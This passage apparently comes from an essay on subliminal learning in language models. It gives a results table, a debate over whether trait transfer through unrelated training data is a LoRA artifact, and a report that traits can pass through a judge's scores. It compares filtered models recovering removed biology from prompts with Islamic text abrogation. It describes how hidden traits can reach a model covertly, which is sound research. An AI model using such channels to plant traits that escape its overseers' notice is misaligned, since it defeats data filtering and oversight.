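| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it an artifact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights and was weak when the LoRA update was very small or very large. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect does not require LoRA. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can even reach a student through the scores a judge gives its answers, though this happened in only 18 of 48 settings and the effects were small.

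According to one explanation that as-Suyuti quotes, God might remove a text but keep its ruling to show how readily Muslims obey without demanding a definitive source. On this view, people know which rule they are following and accept weaker evidence for it. A student model trained on lists of numbers has no rule to follow.

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are a closer parallel to text-only abrogation. They could use the missing biology when the prompt supplied it, much as jurists could derive the stoning penalty from the Prophet's practice without a verse in the codex. Unlike the jurists, who could remember the rule, the models needed the information in the prompt each time.
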